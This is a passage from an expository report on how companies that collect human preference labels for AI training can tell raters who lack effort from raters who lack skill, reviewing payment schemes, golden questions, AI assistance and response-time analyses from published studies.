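Shah and Zhou's own scheme rewards raters for admitting that they don't know. A rater may skip any question, and her pay depends on a few golden questions that she can't identify. In their example with three golden questions, the reward starts at 10 cents and doubles with each one she answers correctly. Skipping one leaves the reward unchanged, and a single wrong answer reduces it to zero.

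The company chooses a confidence threshold T above which it wants raters to answer, and each correct golden answer multiplies the reward by 1/T. If a rater thinks she is right with probability p, answering multiplies her expected pay by p/T, while skipping leaves it unchanged. She therefore expects to earn more by answering when p is above T and skipping when it is below.

Doubling the reward corresponds to T = 1/2, which is too low for preference pairs. Someone who hasn't read either answer still has a 50% chance of being right, so guessing would pay as much as skipping on average. With T = 3/4, each correct answer raises the reward by a third.

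| Result on three golden questions | Pay with T = 1/2 | Pay with T = 3/4 |
|---|---|---|
| All skipped | 10 cents | 34 cents |
| One correct, two skipped | 20 cents | 45 cents |
| Two correct, one skipped | 40 cents | 60 cents |
| All correct | 80 cents | 80 cents |
| Any wrong | 0 | 0 |

A rater who flips a coin on every pair gets all three golden questions right one time in eight, so she averages 10 cents. At T = 3/4, she would earn 34 cents by skipping every pair. Skipping keeps her guesses out of the dataset, but the company pays her without getting any preference data. Adding golden questions reduces both amounts. With ten, she would average less than a tenth of a cent by guessing and earn 4.5 cents by skipping, while a rater who got all ten right would still earn 80 cents.

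Shah and Zhou prove that this harsh rule is the only one that meets two requirements. Raters must have an incentive to skip exactly when their confidence is below T, and a rater whose every attempted golden answer is wrong must get the minimum payment. A gentler rule, which adds up a reward for each question and gives a smaller one for a skip, also makes honest skipping worthwhile, but it pays a rater who answers by flipping a coin half the maximum on average, however many golden questions there are.

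The proof assumes that each question has one correct answer, but careful raters sometimes disagree about preferences. At a margin of 3, a careful rater picks the better answer 95% of the time. If she answered ten golden questions with that margin, she would lose her whole reward in 38% of batches. At a margin of 6, she would lose it in about 2%. The scheme therefore needs golden questions on which nearly all careful raters agree.

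Shah and Zhou tested the scheme on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, with nine jobs that ranged from labeling images to transcribing speech. For each job, 35 workers used an ordinary interface that paid a fixed sum per correct answer, 35 had the skip option and the multiplying reward, and 35 also stated how confident they were. The workers who could skip made far fewer errors on the questions they attempted, at a similar or lower total cost. Some of that improvement comes from leaving out hard questions. But on the five multiple-choice jobs, majority votes over all the questions were also more accurate in most cases, and the error rate often fell by half or more. Because the skip option and the new reward were introduced together, their effects can't be separated. Shah and Zhou call the experiments preliminary, because workers who use a payment rule for only a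 few minutes have little time to learn how to exploit it.

Letting raters skip questions can reveal a lack of skill that a forced choice would hide. If the layman knows that he can't judge the digoxin pair, he skips it, and the company can send it to a pharmacist. Shah and Zhou suggest using skips this way, with the pattern of skips as an estimate of each question's difficulty. If a company removes the skip option, as at least one has done with its contract raters, it gets a guess instead and can't tell that the rater lacked the knowledge to judge.

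A single skip is still ambiguous. The programmer who hasn't read a pair is no more confident about it than the layman, so she should skip it too. A competent rater may also skip a close call, because at a margin of 1 her chance of picking the better answer is 73%, just under the threshold of 3/4. Comparing raters helps explain a skip. If pharmacists answer a pair that laymen skip, the laymen probably lack the knowledge to judge it, and if everyone skips it, the two answers are probably close. Someone who skips pairs that nearly everyone else finds easy is probably not reading.

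The scheme also relies on raters knowing how much they know. The layman who trusts the answer that sounds like a doctor's may feel 90% sure of it, so he will answer rather than skip. If the pair is a golden question, he will lose everything, just as a guesser would. Shah and Zhou concede that real people know their own confidence only roughly, which is why they ask for coarse levels such as "moderately sure" rather than an exact probability. Skips can therefore identify raters who know they are unable to judge a pair, but not those who sincerely believe a wrong answer.

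### Paying raters for agreeing

Peer prediction doesn't need the trusted answers or repeated pairs that all these schemes rely on. It pays raters according to how their labels compare with those of other raters. Paying for agreement alone would reward raters for all choosing the left response, so Dasgupta and Ghosh subtract the agreement expected by chance. For each pair, a rater earns 1 if her label matches another rater's and 0 if it doesn't, minus the rate at which the two would match if each chose left or right at random with her usual frequencies. The company estimates those frequencies from other pairs.

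If everyone always clicks on the left, raters agree 100% of the time, but the expected agreement is also 100%, so they earn nothing. Coin-flippers agree half the time, which is also the expected rate, so they earn nothing either. Suppose the better answer is on the left in half of the pairs, and two careful raters are each right 80% of the time. They agree on 68% of the pairs, compared with 50% expected by chance, so each earns 0.18 per pair. A careful rater who can get only 60% right earns 0.06 per pair when the company compares her with one of them. Pay depends on both skill and effort, so a low total again doesn't reveal which is lacking.

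Dasgupta and Ghosh prove that if everyone else reads carefully and reports honestly, each rater does best by doing the same. They also prove that no other stable pattern of behaviour pays raters more. For the second result, they assume that a rater who makes no effort learns nothing about a pair. *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth* (Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown, 2016) points out that raters can usually learn something at a glance. For example, a student marking an essay can see its length and formatting without reading it.

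Length works the same way for preference labels. Suppose every rater picks the longer answer, which is on the left half of the time. They agree on every pair, and because chance agreement is 50%, each earns 0.50 per pair. That is nearly three times what the careful raters earned, for almost no work. Gao and colleagues prove that no scheme can rule this out if it relies only on raters' reports and the company doesn't know in advance how those reports should be distributed. Without that knowledge, the company can't distinguish agreement about quality from agreement about a surface cue.

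Sincere mistakes earn the same reward when raters share them. If the laymen all trust the answer that sounds like a doctor's, they agree with one another and collect the full 0.50. Suppose that answer is correct in half of the medical pairs. A pharmacist who judges every pair correctly then matches the laymen only half the time and earns nothing, so she would earn more by copying their answers.

Gao and colleagues recommend a simpler scheme in which the company, with some probability, compares a rater's label with a trusted person's and pays for agreement, and otherwise pays a fixed sum. They show that this takes fewer trusted labels than adding the same kind of spot check to any peer-prediction scheme they knew of that fitted their setting. The combined version needs more because its spot checks have to outweigh the reward for settling on a shared cue, which a fixed sum doesn't create.

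Their basic model is an extreme case in which the easy cue takes no effort to see, is identical for everyone and is unrelated to quality, though they state that the results extend to less extreme cases. *Spot Check Equivalence* (2024) singles out the assumption that the cues match perfectly, but still considers the criticism potentially very strong because easy cues are common. It also describes a scheme by Kong and Schoenebeck that tries to avoid the problem by paying careful raters to predict the easy signal. A rater who has read both answers can tell which one a hurried colleague would pick, but the colleague can't predict the careful rater's judgment. The scheme assumes a hierarchy in which raters higher up, through more effort or more expertise, know everything that those below them know. It would therefore reward the pharmacist properly, but it would put a lazy pharmacist and a diligent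 layman at the same level.

Other work adapts peer prediction to preference data. The original model assumes that each item has a true quality, which doesn't suit matters of taste. *Carrot and Stick* (Chen, Feng and Yu, 2024) proposes a payment for comparisons that needs no true answer. It assumes that if people tend to prefer A to B and B to C, they prefer A to C at least as strongly as either, as in the Bradley-Terry model. Honest reporting is then a stable outcome, and it pays more than any other stable outcome in which all raters follow the same strategy.

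Payment schemes usually guarantee that honesty maximizes a rater's average agreement score, but this may not make honesty the best strategy when pay isn't proportional to the score, as with a pass-or-fail bonus. In *Stochastically Dominant Peer Prediction*, Zhang, Pennock and colleagues (2025) looked for a stronger guarantee, that honesty improves the whole distribution of scores, which would make it the best strategy under any payment that rises with the score. They found that no existing scheme provides this guarantee without strong assumptions.

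### Planted errors in AI suggestions

Many labeling tools show the rater an AI model's suggestion, which she can accept or correct. For a preference pair, the suggestion might be that the left-hand answer is better. As the AI improves, a rater who accepts every suggestion scores higher. If the AI is right on 99% of pairs, she can be right on 99% without reading any of them, and perfect work would add one percentage point.

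In *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*, Yin, Su and Li (2026) calculate how much a company must pay a rater to keep checking an AI's labels. In their simplest example, a rater would need e²/2 to make up for the effort of catching a share e of the AI's mistakes. If the company pays a reward R for each correct label and the AI errs with probability p, she chooses e = pR. To have her catch 80% of the mistakes, the company must pay 8 per correct label when the AI is wrong on 10% of pairs, and 80 when it is wrong on 1%. In both cases, only 0.32 would make up for her effort.

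More elaborate rules may let pay rise more slowly, but Yin and colleagues prove that under any rule based only on accuracy, the pay needed to sustain effort grows without limit as p approaches zero. The result covers both payment by agreement and ordinary golden questions, on which the AI is as accurate as it is elsewhere.

Their remedy is for the company to deliberately show a wrong suggestion on a small share ρ of pairs and pay the rater a bonus b if she corrects it. In the same example, she now chooses e = ρb. With errors on 5% of pairs and a bonus of 16, she again catches 80% of mistakes, and the bonus costs the company an average of 0.64 per pair, even as the AI improves.

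All this depends on raters not recognising the planted errors. A rater who could spot them at a glance would correct those, collect the bonuses and accept everything else unread. Partial recognition does less damage, because her effort depends on how likely she thinks an ordinary pair is to contain a planted error. If her estimate falls from 5% to 4%, the share of mistakes she catches on ordinary pairs falls from 80% to 64%. Yin and colleagues suggest reusing mistakes that the AI really made and that people later corrected, since those look like any other AI mistake. Altering correct suggestions is easier on a large scale, but raters may learn what the alterations look like. A rater who privately consults her own chatbot is a harder problem, because the company can't make that chatbot err. It can only choose pairs on which chatbots tend to fail, and those may not resemble the rest of the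 work.

Yin and colleagues tested the scheme on survey and protein data with simulated raters. Estimating an average or an odds ratio to a given precision cost roughly 70% to 80% less than with the methods they compared it to. The simulated raters followed the model's rule for choosing effort, so a company could expect these savings if real raters did the same.

The model also assumes that a rater who makes a full effort catches every error, so it doesn't allow for an unable rater. Suppose the company reverses the AI's verdict on the digoxin pair. The layman checks it conscientiously, finds the confident answer convincing and accepts the wrong verdict. He loses the bonus, just as the programmer does when she accepts it unread. As with golden questions, the company can measure effort separately from skill only by using errors that anyone who reads the pair would notice. Reused AI mistakes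 may become less suitable for this as models improve, because the remaining mistakes are likely to be ones that careful people also miss.

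## Experiments that change pay, checks or help

A bonus can't improve the labels of raters who are already doing their best. A company can test whether its raters are holding back by dividing them into groups at random and changing one thing for each group while keeping the task the same. One group gets higher stakes, such as a bonus for accuracy, and another gets help, such as training, more time or a search engine. If labels improve with higher stakes, the raters were holding back effort, and if they improve only with help, the raters lacked skill.

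### Comparing higher stakes with help

A bonus should improve the programmer's Python labels, and a search engine should improve the layman's digoxin label. An experiment on a whole group of raters has four possible results.

| | Help improves the labels | Help makes no difference |
|---|---|---|
| Higher stakes improve the labels | Raters lacked both effort and skill, or the help saved them effort | Raters lacked effort |
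| Higher stakes make no difference | Raters lacked skill | The labels were already as good as they could be, or the bonus and the help were too small or of the wrong kind |

If higher stakes and help both improve the ratings, it is hard to tell whether raters were unwilling or unable, because help often saves effort. Showing the relevant page of a drug handbook next to the digoxin pair would help a layman who didn't know where to look, but it would also help a pharmacist who couldn't be bothered to look. Higher stakes can also raise skill, since a rater with enough money at stake might spend an evening reading about drug interactions.

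The result also describes the group, not individual raters. Both changes will improve the average whether half of the raters skip pairs and the other half lack knowledge, or every rater has a little of both problems.

If higher stakes make no difference to accuracy, response times can help explain why. Raters who slow down but get no more pairs right have probably tried harder and reached the limit of their skill. Those who don't slow down may already have been working as hard as they could, or the bonus may have been too small to matter to them.

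Pay can also change who does the work. If a company advertises the same job at two rates, better-qualified raters may choose the higher rate, and the labels will improve even though nobody tries harder. Ho, Suri and colleagues (2015) avoided this problem in *Incentivizing High Quality Crowdwork*, a study on Amazon Mechanical Turk. They paid workers five cents to sign up for notices about future tasks, then randomly assigned 800 of them to four versions of a job with different pay. Each worker could see only her own version. About the same number of workers finished each version, so the pay offered doesn't seem to have affected who took part.

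As with expert comparison, the company needs far fewer labels if the pairs are clear. Suppose a bonus would make raters who flip a coin on half of their pairs judge every pair carefully. For an 80% chance of detecting the change, with a 5% risk of a false alarm, the company would need about 200 labels from each group at a margin of 1 and about 30 at a margin of 3. The labels should come from many raters, because one person's labels tend to share the same faults. The company also needs to know the better answer in each pair, which for hard pairs means paying experts.

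### Tasks that respond to money

Ho and colleagues offered bonuses for accuracy on four tasks. The base pay was 50 cents and the bonus was a dollar.

| Task | Effect of the bonus | Did workers who took longer do better? |
|---|---|---|
| Finding 20 typos in an article | 1.3 more typos found | Yes, by 0.42 typos per minute |
| Spotting differences in 20 pairs of images | More correct answers | Yes, by 0.17 answers per minute |
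| Transcribing handwriting | No significant effect | No |
| Transcribing heavily accented speech | No significant effect | No |

The two failures probably have different causes. Workers without a bonus transcribed 95.2% of the handwritten words correctly, so they had little room to improve. With the accented speech they got only 75.4% right, and bonuses for reaching 80%, 85% or 90% made no significant difference. Ho and colleagues suggest that the workers had reached the limit of their abilities. That's plausible, but they didn't test whether help would raise accuracy. The case for missing skill would be much stronger if workers familiar with the accents had done better, or if practice on similar recordings had improved accuracy.

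Even where money worked, the size and terms of the bonus mattered. A five-cent bonus for proofreading had little or no effect. Workers found more typos when the bonus required them to match 75% of what the others had found, but not clearly more when it required 100%, perhaps because some gave up. A layperson who can't reach a pass mark has the same reason to stop trying.

These details help explain why an earlier paper, *The Effects of Performance-Contingent Financial Incentives in Online Labor Markets* (Yin, Chen and Sun, 2013), found that the size of a bonus alone affected neither quality nor effort. Ho and colleagues point out that in one such experiment by the same team, the base pay was one cent and the smallest bonus was four cents. Even that bonus may have been enough to get workers' best effort, and there was no group without a bonus for comparison.

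Even without a bonus, workers on Mechanical Turk have a reason to try hard, because an employer can reject their work, which denies them pay and damages their record. When Ho and colleagues guaranteed payment to anyone who found a single typo, workers without a bonus found 1.5 fewer typos than those without the guarantee. Fear of rejection had apparently been making them work harder. This may also be why an unconditional extra dollar improved proofreading about as much as the accuracy bonus did, since workers had more to lose. The accuracy bonus was cheaper, at an average total of 97 cents per worker compared with $1.50. A company whose raters already fear dismissal may therefore see little effect from a bonus, even if those raters would do much less without the fear.

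To predict whether bonuses will work, Ho and colleagues recommend running a small trial at fixed pay and plotting each worker's time against the quality of her work. If slower workers do no better, a bonus probably won't help. This test could be misleading for preference labels, because unable raters may spend a long time on pairs and still get them wrong, while experts get them right quickly. The plot could then be flat even though many raters would improve if they took more care.

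### Very high stakes

A dollar may be too little to get people to do their best work. In *Cognitive Biases*, Enke, Gneezy and colleagues (2023) tested a much larger sum with 1,236 university students in Nairobi, who solved problems that people commonly get wrong. The researchers offered some students 130 Kenyan shillings (about $1.30) for a correct answer and others 13,000 shillings, more than the median participant's monthly income.

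Students with the larger bonus spent 39% longer on the problems, but they did significantly better on only one type, the Cognitive Reflection Test. In one question of this kind, a bat and a ball cost 110 shillings together, the bat costs 100 more than the ball, and the student has to work out the price of the ball. Most people first think of 10, but the answer is 5. The larger bonus raised the share of correct answers on this test from 38% to about 48%.

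In a harder problem, students had to work out how likely a woman with a positive test result is to have breast cancer, given that 1% of women have it and that the test detects 80% of cancers but also gives a positive result for 9.6% of healthy women. The answer is about 8%, because healthy women are so numerous that most positive results come from them. On problems like this one, stated in percentages, 11% of answers were roughly right with the small bonus and 8% with the large one. The difference could easily be chance, but the data rule out an improvement of more than about four percentage points from the larger bonus. The estimates were less precise for versions that used whole numbers of women and a diagram, where an improvement of up to 18 points remains possible.

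Enke and colleagues conclude that extra effort helps people to resist a tempting first answer, but that harder problems require "the right way of looking at the problem". The same may be true of preference labels. If a rater is drawn to the longer answer, a bonus could improve her label by making her look again, since she might then notice that half of the answer is repetition. Rereading the digoxin pair wouldn't help the layman, because he would still lack the medical knowledge to compare the answers.

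The students couldn't look anything up and faced only two paid questions. A rater with a month's pay at stake and several weeks to earn it could study or ask a pharmacist, so the experiment probably understates how much pay can improve performance over a longer period. The results are still a reason for managers not to expect too much from bonuses. Enke and colleagues asked 68 economists and students with relevant training to predict the results, and on average they expected the larger bonus to raise performance by about a quarter.

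### Golden questions and instructed questions

Liu, Cai and colleagues ran an experiment on preference labels themselves, keeping the pay the same and changing the check that decided who got a bonus. They recruited 90 raters through Prolific, a website that finds participants for online studies, and asked each to choose the safer answer in nine pairs. The prompts were risky requests, such as how to smuggle weapons across a border. Two of the nine pairs were checks, and a rater who got both right received a bonus of half the base pay.

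For 45 of the raters, the checks were golden questions, the two pairs for which a reward model predicted the better answer with the highest confidence. The other 45 raters saw the same two pairs as instructed questions, with a sentence added to the prompt stating which answer to select. The researchers measured accuracy on the remaining seven pairs, counting a label as correct if it matched the one in the original dataset. They had chosen pairs for which that label was fairly clear.

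| Type of check | Accuracy of raters who passed both checks | Accuracy of raters who failed at least one | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Golden questions | 92.2% | 81.1% | 11.1 points |
| Instructed questions | 90.3% | 83.3% | 7.0 points |

Liu, Cai and colleagues conclude that golden questions are better at identifying good raters, but their result supports this only weakly. The two gaps differ by 4.1 percentage points, which is less than a third of one pair per rater. With 45 raters in each group, a rough calculation puts the standard error of that difference at five points at least, so the difference could easily be due to chance.

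Even if the difference is real, it doesn't show that golden questions are better at catching unwilling raters. An instructed question requires only that the rater read the instruction, but a golden question also requires her to judge which answer is safer. A rater with poor judgment about safety would tend to get both the golden questions and the other seven pairs wrong, which widens the gap. Golden questions could therefore have produced the stronger result because they test both effort and skill. That's useful for a company that only wants accurate labels, but not for one deciding whether to offer raters a bonus or training.

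Instructed questions are easy to recognise, so a rater can look for the instruction and ignore everything else. They can also fail careful raters. In the version that Liu, Cai and colleagues published, one question required raters to select an answer explaining how to make an ex-partner feel bad, although the task was to choose the safer answer. A rater who compared the two answers carefully but overlooked the added instruction would have failed.

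Raters can also pass by luck, since there are only two checks and a rater who flips a coin on every pair has a one-in-four chance of passing both. The experiment can't show how much effort the bonus produced, because both groups were offered the same bonus.

Passing easy golden questions is weak evidence of skill on hard pairs. The layman could correctly label all nine pairs in this experiment and still choose the wrong answer about digoxin. To test him on medicine, the company needs pairs whose answers a pharmacist, not just a reward model, has verified.

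A company could mix easy golden questions with expert-verified hard ones, then vary the stakes and the help raters get. If a rater fails only the hard questions and a bonus improves her results, she had been holding back. If a search engine improves them but a bonus doesn't, she probably needed the help.

### A check for consistent answers

Another kind of check needs no right answer. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky (2022), in *The Authenticity Gap in Human Evaluation*, showed 60 raters images that appeared to come from pairs of different image generators. For each pair, they asked how likely it was, in percent, that the first generator was better than the second, and how likely it was that the second was better than the first. The two percentages should add up to about 100, and the researchers removed anyone whose total exceeded 110 on any of four comparisons. They also removed people who weren't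 native English speakers or who had submitted the survey more than once, which left 29 of the 60 raters.

The consistency check probably accounts for most of the losses. In a similar experiment with stories, the researchers filtered only for language and repeated submissions and lost 10 of 100 raters. All the raters in both experiments had more than 98% of their past work on Mechanical Turk approved, so a good approval record doesn't guarantee consistent answers.

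Ethayarajh and Jurafsky describe the check as a way to filter out raters who understand probability poorly, which is a lack of skill. But a rater who typed numbers without thinking could fail it too. She would pass all four comparisons only about one time in eight if she chose each percentage at random, though she would always pass if she typed 50 every time. A company could separate lack of skill from lack of effort by offering some raters a bonus for consistent answers and giving others a short explanation of percentages with an example. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky only removed the inconsistent raters, and the remaining answers then favored the better generator more strongly.

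### Feedback during the work

Raters can also learn from golden questions if the company shows them the right answer as soon as they respond. Hettiachchi, Schaekermann and colleagues tested this in *The Challenge of Variable Effort Crowdsourcing and How Visible Gold Can Help*, with Mechanical Turk workers who drew boxes around faces in photographs. Each photograph contained 1 to 14 faces, and quality fell as the number of faces rose. The researchers scored each box by how closely it overlapped with the correct one, gave missed faces a zero, and averaged the scores on a scale from 0 to 100.

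The average was 73.7 without feedback and 75.5 when about one photograph in five was a golden question with feedback. An improved version that added a running score, bonuses for good work and exclusion for repeated failures reached 79.3. Paying workers by the number of faces in each photograph did worse than the ordinary scheme, at 69.1. Paying a very small base rate and a later bonus for each correct face did worse still, at 59.5, perhaps because workers didn't trust the bonus enough to make the effort.

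Feedback helped these workers and pay didn't, but the feedback came with higher stakes, so the result doesn't establish that they lacked skill. Even in the basic version, the researchers warned workers that poor results on the golden questions would exclude them from future tasks. Workers scored about the same in a version that replaced the warning with a bonus, and no version gave feedback alone.

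Quality declined as workers did more photographs, both when they got no feedback and when all the golden questions came at the start, but it stayed steady when golden questions kept appearing. Workers who had only lacked skill should have kept what they learned at the start, so the later questions probably sustained their effort. But workers who received feedback didn't spend more time on each photograph. Many of them also left after a few photographs, and those who stayed may have been better from the beginning. Hettiachchi and colleagues therefore give good evidence that visible golden questions improve a dataset, but they don't show whether the improvement came from learning, effort or the departure of weak workers.

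### AI help and copying

AI models can now give raters much of the help that once required a colleague, such as finding sources or pointing out errors, but raters may simply copy the AI's verdict. If raters working alone are right on 70% of pairs and an AI is right on 80%, raters who copy the AI on a random half of the pairs will be right on 75%. The labels improve even though the raters' own judgment hasn't, and the company could have got better labels by using the AI alone.

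The company can detect copying by measuring the raters' accuracy separately on pairs that the AI gets right and pairs that it gets wrong. In this example, accuracy rises from 70% to 85% where the AI is right and falls from 70% to 35% where it's wrong. Help that makes people better judges should raise accuracy where the AI is right without lowering it where the AI is wrong.

By that standard, the kind of help matters a great deal. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) asked people recruited through Prolific to judge whether sentences written by Google's Gemini models were factually accurate. People working alone were right 75.1% of the time, and an AI fact-checker 87.7%. But on the 280 sentences where the AI's confidence was lowest, a majority vote among the people was right 71.3% of the time and the AI 60.5%. The researchers then gave people various kinds of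 AI help with these sentences.

When the AI showed people only search results and quotations from sources, they did better where the AI was right and no worse where it was wrong. When it also showed its explanation, verdict and confidence, they relied on it too much. In a setup where the AI judged the sentences it was confident about and people judged the rest, showing people the search results and quotations raised overall accuracy from 89.3% to 91.3%. If people judged the same 280 sentences with and without this evidence, their accuracy on those sentences must have risen from 71% to about 85%.

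That's a large improvement without copying, but it doesn't prove that people lacked skill, because they were already allowed to search the web. Some may not have known how to find good evidence, and others may not have bothered until it appeared on the screen. Another group with a bonus for accuracy and no AI help would have separated these explanations.

The effects of practice give some support to the view that raters lacked skill. As people gained experience with the task, their own accuracy improved, even the evidence stopped helping them, and seeing the AI's verdicts now made their labels worse. Practice alone would be unlikely to fix the problem if unwillingness to search were the whole cause, although accuracy may also have risen because weaker raters dropped out. Either way, Jain and colleagues show that a company can't test a form of help once and assume it will keep working for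 experienced raters.

In a more recent experiment, most of the benefit of AI help came from people adopting the AI's correct answers. Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, gave people questions about science, facts, long texts and deceptive behaviour. On the questions where GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model, was least confident, people were right 28.4% of the time working alone and 38.3% of the time when they saw the model's two most likely answers with short explanations. They would have scored 37.7% by always copying the model's choice.

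Accuracy rose by 17.4 percentage points on questions the model got right and by 5.3 points on those it got wrong, though the smaller increase could be due to chance. About two-thirds of the total improvement came from the first group. The help did little to make people better at catching the model's mistakes, which is what a company needs from human raters once AI models can label most pairs correctly.

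Xu and colleagues also tried dividing each question into smaller ones and asking people only about the parts on which the model was unsure. This raised accuracy by 25 points on questions about long texts, but not on questions about whether an AI was being deceptive. They suspect that the smaller questions covered what was said in a conversation but not whether the AI was deceiving anyone. Dividing up a task can save raters time, but it helps those who lack the skill for the whole task only if the parts direct their attention to what matters.

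People can do better with AI help than either they or the AI would do alone. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026), people checked whether court cases met the legal requirements for a default judgment, a ruling against someone who hasn't responded to a lawsuit. Without help, they were less accurate than an AI assistant on every requirement. With its help, they caught most of its mistakes and outperformed it on most requirements. They accepted some wrong recommendations on points that unassisted people got right, but the gains from accepting correct ones were larger. One likely reason is that a reviewer can check a legal requirement against the documents she has, while the layman has nothing to check a claim about digoxin against.

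Where such checking is difficult, a company can ask raters to choose an answer before they see the AI's advice. Jain and colleagues cite earlier studies in which this reduced over-reliance. It would also give the company a label from before the advice and one from after it for each pair. A rater whose first labels look random and whose final labels always match the AI's is adding nothing to the AI's labels. A rater who corrects her first label when the AI is right and keeps it when the AI is wrong is using the advice well.

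## Signs in how raters work: time, position and use of chatbots

Besides the label, labeling software can record how long each pair stayed on the screen, whether the rater scrolled to the end of both answers, which sources she opened, which side she chose, and how often she chose the same side many times in a row. If raters must give a written reason, the software can also log their keystrokes and any text they paste in. Xu and Malkin (2026), in *A Penny for Your Prompts*, used a script on the survey page to collect timing, clicks, keystrokes, pasted text and switches to other browser tabs from 250 participants.

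A company can record how raters work without changing anyone's pay or tasks. A few of these records are close to proof, but most are ambiguous. A rater who never scrolled down can't have read all of an answer that runs off the bottom of the screen. But a pharmacist who leaves the page for two minutes may be looking up digoxin or answering an email.

### Answers that come too fast

Researchers in educational testing met the same problem earlier. When a test doesn't count towards a student's grade, a low score may mean that she didn't know the answers or didn't care. Wise and Kong (2005) studied tests of this kind with generous time limits and found very fast answers throughout the test, not only at the end. Such answers tend to be right about as often as random guesses.

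Wise and Kong's measure, response-time effort, is the share of questions on which a student took longer than a cutoff time. The researcher sets each question's cutoff too short for anyone to have read the question, and counts any faster answer as a guess. A student who rushes through 6 of 30 questions has a response-time effort of 80%.

Wise and DeMars (2006), in *An Application of Item Response Time*, built this idea into item response theory. In their effort-moderated model, the chance that a slower answer is right depends on the student's ability and the question's difficulty, as in the standard model. For a faster answer, the chance is one divided by the number of options, regardless of ability, so fast answers have no effect on the estimate of the student's ability. On real and simulated data with many fast guesses, the model fitted better than the standard one and estimated the questions'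 properties and the test's precision more accurately. Its ability scores also agreed better with other measures of the same ability.

The method also works for preference labels. Two answers of 300 words each take about two and a half minutes to read at 240 words a minute. A rater who labels the pair after 12 seconds has had time to read only about 48 words, so she can't have read both. The company should set the limit well below two and a half minutes, because some people skim and some pairs are easy to judge early, for instance when one answer is in the wrong language. A 30-second limit would catch only raters who would have had to read more than 1,200 words a minute to finish both answers.

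Suppose two raters each label 200 golden questions and both get 80% right. The first answers 50 pairs in under 30 seconds each and gets half of those right, but she gets 90% of the other 150 right. The second spends more than 30 seconds on every pair. The first rater's response-time effort is therefore 75%, and the second's is 100%. Their total scores are the same, but their response times suggest that the first needs a lighter quota and the second needs training.

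Golden questions can also be used to check the 30-second limit. If labels made faster than that are right 70% of the time, instead of the 50% expected from guessing, then either some of them are real judgments or the rater is using something she can see at a glance, such as length.

Response time is better at showing whether a rater read a pair than why she didn't. After four pairs about drug interactions, a layman may recognise the fifth from its first line, know that he can't judge it, and click at once. He looks unwilling, but he stopped reading because he lacked the knowledge. Testing researchers have also had to deal with this link between ability and apparent effort. *Enhancing Effort-Moderated Item Response Theory Models by Evaluating a Two-Step Estimation Method* (2024) tests versions of the effort-moderated model that allow a student's tendency to guess to be related to her ability.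 In *Assessing the Accuracy of Parameter Estimates in the Presence of Rapid Guessing*, Rios (2021) simulated time limits that misclassified some answers. The effort-moderated model still estimated ability better than the standard model when guessers were as able as everyone else on average, but not necessarily when they weren't. Guesses mistaken for careful answers usually harmed the ability estimates more than careful answers mistaken for guesses.

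A minimum time limit also misses half-hearted work. *Changes in rapid-guessing behavior over a series of assessments* (DeMars, 2007) compared students' results in the first and fourth weeks of a testing programme. Students guessed less and scored higher in the first week. Effort-moderated scoring narrowed the gap, and removing students who had guessed quickly on 5 or more of the 30 questions narrowed it further, probably because those students had also put little effort into some of their slower answers. Raters who know about a limit can evade it altogether by leaving each pair open while they do something else.

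### When speed means a strong preference

Psychologists often interpret a fast choice in nearly the opposite way. In their drift-diffusion model, a person comparing two options gathers noisy evidence until it reaches a fixed level, called a barrier, in favour of one of them. Evidence builds up faster when the options are further apart, so easy choices are quick and close calls are slow. If a careful rater follows the model, her labels follow the Bradley-Terry rule and her average decision time depends on the margin m:

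$$\frac{\text{average decision time}}{\text{average decision time for a tie}} = \frac{\tanh(m/2)}{m/2}$$

Compared with a tie, a decision takes 92% as long at a margin of 1, 60% as long at a margin of 3, and 33% as long at a margin of 6. A careful rater nearly always picks the better answer at margins of both 3 and 6, so a few labels aren't enough to tell which pair has the larger margin. Decision times can help, because a decision at a margin of 6 takes only a little more than half as long as one at a margin of 3.

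Sawarni, Sarmasarkar and Syrgkanis (2025), in *Preference Learning with Response Time*, use this relation to train reward models. They prove that, for simple linear reward models, the error grows exponentially with the size of the true scores when training on labels alone, but only polynomially when response times are added. Their method also did better in experiments on synthetic and partly synthetic data, including an image task. *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) uses response times to adapt a reward model to new groups of people. Echenique, Fallah and colleagues (2026), in *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, use response times to recover the average preference of people with different tastes, even when each person gives only one label.

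These methods conflict with response-time effort when a rater isn't reading. Response-time effort would discard the programmer's 12-second label as a guess, but a method that treats speed as a sign of strong preference would count it among her strongest. If she clicks at random, her fast labels will tend to cancel out, though they add noise. If she always clicks on the longer answer, the method will infer that she strongly prefers longer answers.

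The drift-diffusion model can represent haste, because Sawarni and colleagues allow the barrier to vary between people and tasks. A rater with a low barrier decides on little evidence. An unable rater might have a normal barrier but notice less of the difference between the answers, so her evidence builds up slowly. The table compares a careful rater with one whose barrier is half as high and one who notices half the difference. It gives each rater's accuracy and average decision time, as a percentage of the time the careful rater takes when the answers are tied.

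| Margin | Careful rater | Hasty rater (half the barrier) | Weak judge (notices half the difference) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% right, time 92% | 62% right, time 24% | 62% right, time 98% |
| 3 | 95% right, time 60% | 82% right, time 21% | 82% right, time 85% |
| 6 | 99.8% right, time 33% | 95% right, time 15% | 95% right, time 60% |

The hasty rater and the weak judge both follow the temperature curve with θ = 0.5, so their labels look alike, but the hasty rater decides four times as fast. Echenique and colleagues assume in their main analysis that everyone has the same barrier, so haste would look like strong preference under their method.

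In practice, these differences are hard to measure with text, because the formula covers only the time spent deciding. Sawarni and colleagues treat the time needed to take in the options separately. Researchers often assume this time is constant for pictures, but for text it may depend on the passage. If reading takes about 150 seconds and varies by 20 seconds from pair to pair, a two-second difference in deciding time is hard to distinguish from that variation.

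*ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) avoids some of the noise in response times by comparing them only within one rater or a similar group, so a naturally slow reader doesn't look like someone with weak preferences. The method sorts a rater's pairs from fastest to slowest and trains the reward model to predict larger margins for the faster ones. On synthetic data with simulated response times, it matched ordinary Bradley-Terry training with 61% to 83% as many pairs.

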